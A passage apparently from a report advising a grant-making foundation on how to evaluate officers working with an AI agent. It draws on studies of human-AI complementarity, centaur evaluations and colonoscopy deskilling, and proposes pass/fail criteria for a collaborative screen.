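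When Guo and colleagues reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' law school questions, they found that people relied on the AI too much, but this did little harm. Most of the harm came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations that help people tell where the AI is likely to fail, instead of raising or lowering their overall trust.

They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from their answers, so no interface could have produced much complementary performance. The foundation should therefore estimate *R* − *R*₀ before it tests any screen, and delegate or supervise the decision if the figure is close to zero.

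The method requires the person to answer before seeing the system's answer. The ideal score is also hard to estimate when every case is different, because a calculation based on past results can give the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. Their framework allows only a choice between the two original answers, so it can't measure what an officer and an agent gain by reaching a third answer through discussion.

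### Scoring the pair

Most AI benchmarks test a model by itself. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that developers improve what benchmarks measure, so testing models alone steers research towards replacing people.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* says a centaur evaluation has to specify who the people are, what training they get, what they and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. It treats performance as a function *f*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is the computing budget and *L* is minutes of human time. The person alone scores *f*(0, *L*), the AI alone *f*(*K*, 0), and the pair *f*(*K*, *L*).

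The foundation can use this to see how much the officer's time improves the decisions. Suppose the agent alone gets 80 eligibility decisions right, and the pair gets 83 right after 20 minutes of the officer's time and 84 after an hour. The first 20 minutes add three correct decisions and the next 40 add one. If extra time had no effect on the decisions, the officer would have no reason to spend it.

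The Stanford group's own evaluations are still in preparation, but *CentaurEval* (2025) already compares people alone, AI alone and the two together on programming problems. It also analyzed user logs and found that the strongest participants worked out solutions by reasoning with the AI. That is encouraging, though strong programmers might do well however they used the AI, and it is hard to tell from a log whose idea would have prevailed if they had disagreed.

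Kulveit and colleagues want evaluations to cover the quality of the result, the effects on the person (such as learning and mental effort) and how smoothly the person and the AI work together. Because studies with people are slow and expensive, they propose testing models alone first, then with simulated users, and with real people only as a system approaches deployment. But they note that simulated users probably show too little bias and fatigue. Bias and fatigue are among the main reasons an officer might go along with the agent, so the influence tests need real officers.

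A pair can produce better decisions and still not be worth the trouble. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a simple formula for the utility of a team:

utility = collaboration advantage − collaboration disadvantage

The advantage of deciding together is how much better the team performs than its best member alone. The disadvantage is the work of communicating and coordinating, including people's mental effort and the text the AI has to process.

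The benefit of better decisions and the cost of people's time must be measured in the same unit. Suppose an officer and the agent get 84 eligibility decisions right using the shared screen, the agent alone gets 80, and each extra correct decision is worth £200 to the foundation. The advantage is £800. Subtracting ten hours of the officer's time at £40 an hour leaves a utility of £400. With only two extra correct decisions, the utility would be zero.

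This is useful for choosing between screens, but a high utility doesn't mean the officer and the agent decided together. An officer who corrects the agent's factual mistakes but accepts all its value judgements could score very well.

### Skill after the system is switched off

The foundation may need its officers to work without the agent, for example during an outage just before a deadline. A screen that improves today's list could leave them less able to do so.

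The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps, which was active on some days and off on others. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 that doctors performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

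Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without the tool, the figure was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme during the second period, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The rate fell most at the centres where it had been highest, and some decline towards the average was likely there anyway. But the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate.

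A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using an AI tool. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
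| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after the doctors had the tool. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. These doctors also gained nothing from the tool while they had it, so they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced doctors were learning throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

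Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped altogether. Perhaps people pay less attention while they are used to help and recover once it has gone. The foundation would be in a position like the Polish doctors' during an outage, and like the Norwegian doctors' if it cancelled the contract.

The Polish results also show why the choice of comparison group matters. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the AI's help and 22.4% without it, so the tool appears to add about 3 points. But the rate before the AI was introduced was 28.4%, about 3 points higher than the rate with its help. If the foundation's "officer alone" group consists of people who use the agent every day, their unaided work may be worse than it used to be, which would make any screen look better by comparison.

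The foundation should therefore test officers on a few past applications, without the agent, before it introduces the new software. It can repeat the test with different applications every few months, and again after officers have worked without the agent for a while. Each test should include both spotting planted errors and writing criteria, since officers could keep one skill and lose the other. Assigning officers at random to the two screens would show whether one preserves skill better, and comparing them with a group that hasn't started using either would show how much their skills would have changed anyway.

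### Criteria for passing and failing

The foundation can turn the five tests of a collaborative interface into measurements. The thresholds below are proposals, and the foundation should set its own before collecting data. A result between a pass and a fail is a reason to revise the screen and test again.

| Test | What to do | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person shapes goals and options first | Randomise which option the agent favours on four open choices | Officers follow the coin at least 16 points less often than on the approval screen | The confidence interval rules out a fall of 16 points |
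| Knowledge from both sides reaches the decision | Give a relevant fact to the officer only, and another to the agent only | Between 70% and 130% of each fact's full effect reaches the awards | Less than 30% of either fact's effect does |
| Either side can start, interrupt or redirect | Give the officer news midway through, and plant a contradiction that only the agent will notice | Later work takes account of each in at least 80% of sessions | Later work takes account of either one in less than half |
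| Each side's actions are visible, predictable and open to direction | Ask officers to predict the effect of a new weight, make a specified change, and identify whose instructions lie behind a prompt | At least 80% succeed at each | Their predictions are no better than those of people new to the screen |
| The outcome depends on the person's view | Tell half of the officers to favour new groups and the other half established charities | The two sets of awards differ at least half as much as when officers with the same briefs work alone | They differ no more than repeated sessions with a single brief |

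For the last test, suppose that officers working alone with opposite briefs disagree on six of the ten awards, and that repeated sessions with one brief differ by one award. Opposite briefs should then change at least three awards when officers use the shared screen. If they change only one, the officer is still just supervising, however many weights the interface lets them adjust. If they change all six but the agent's facts never affect the awards, the officer is in control but working more or less alone.
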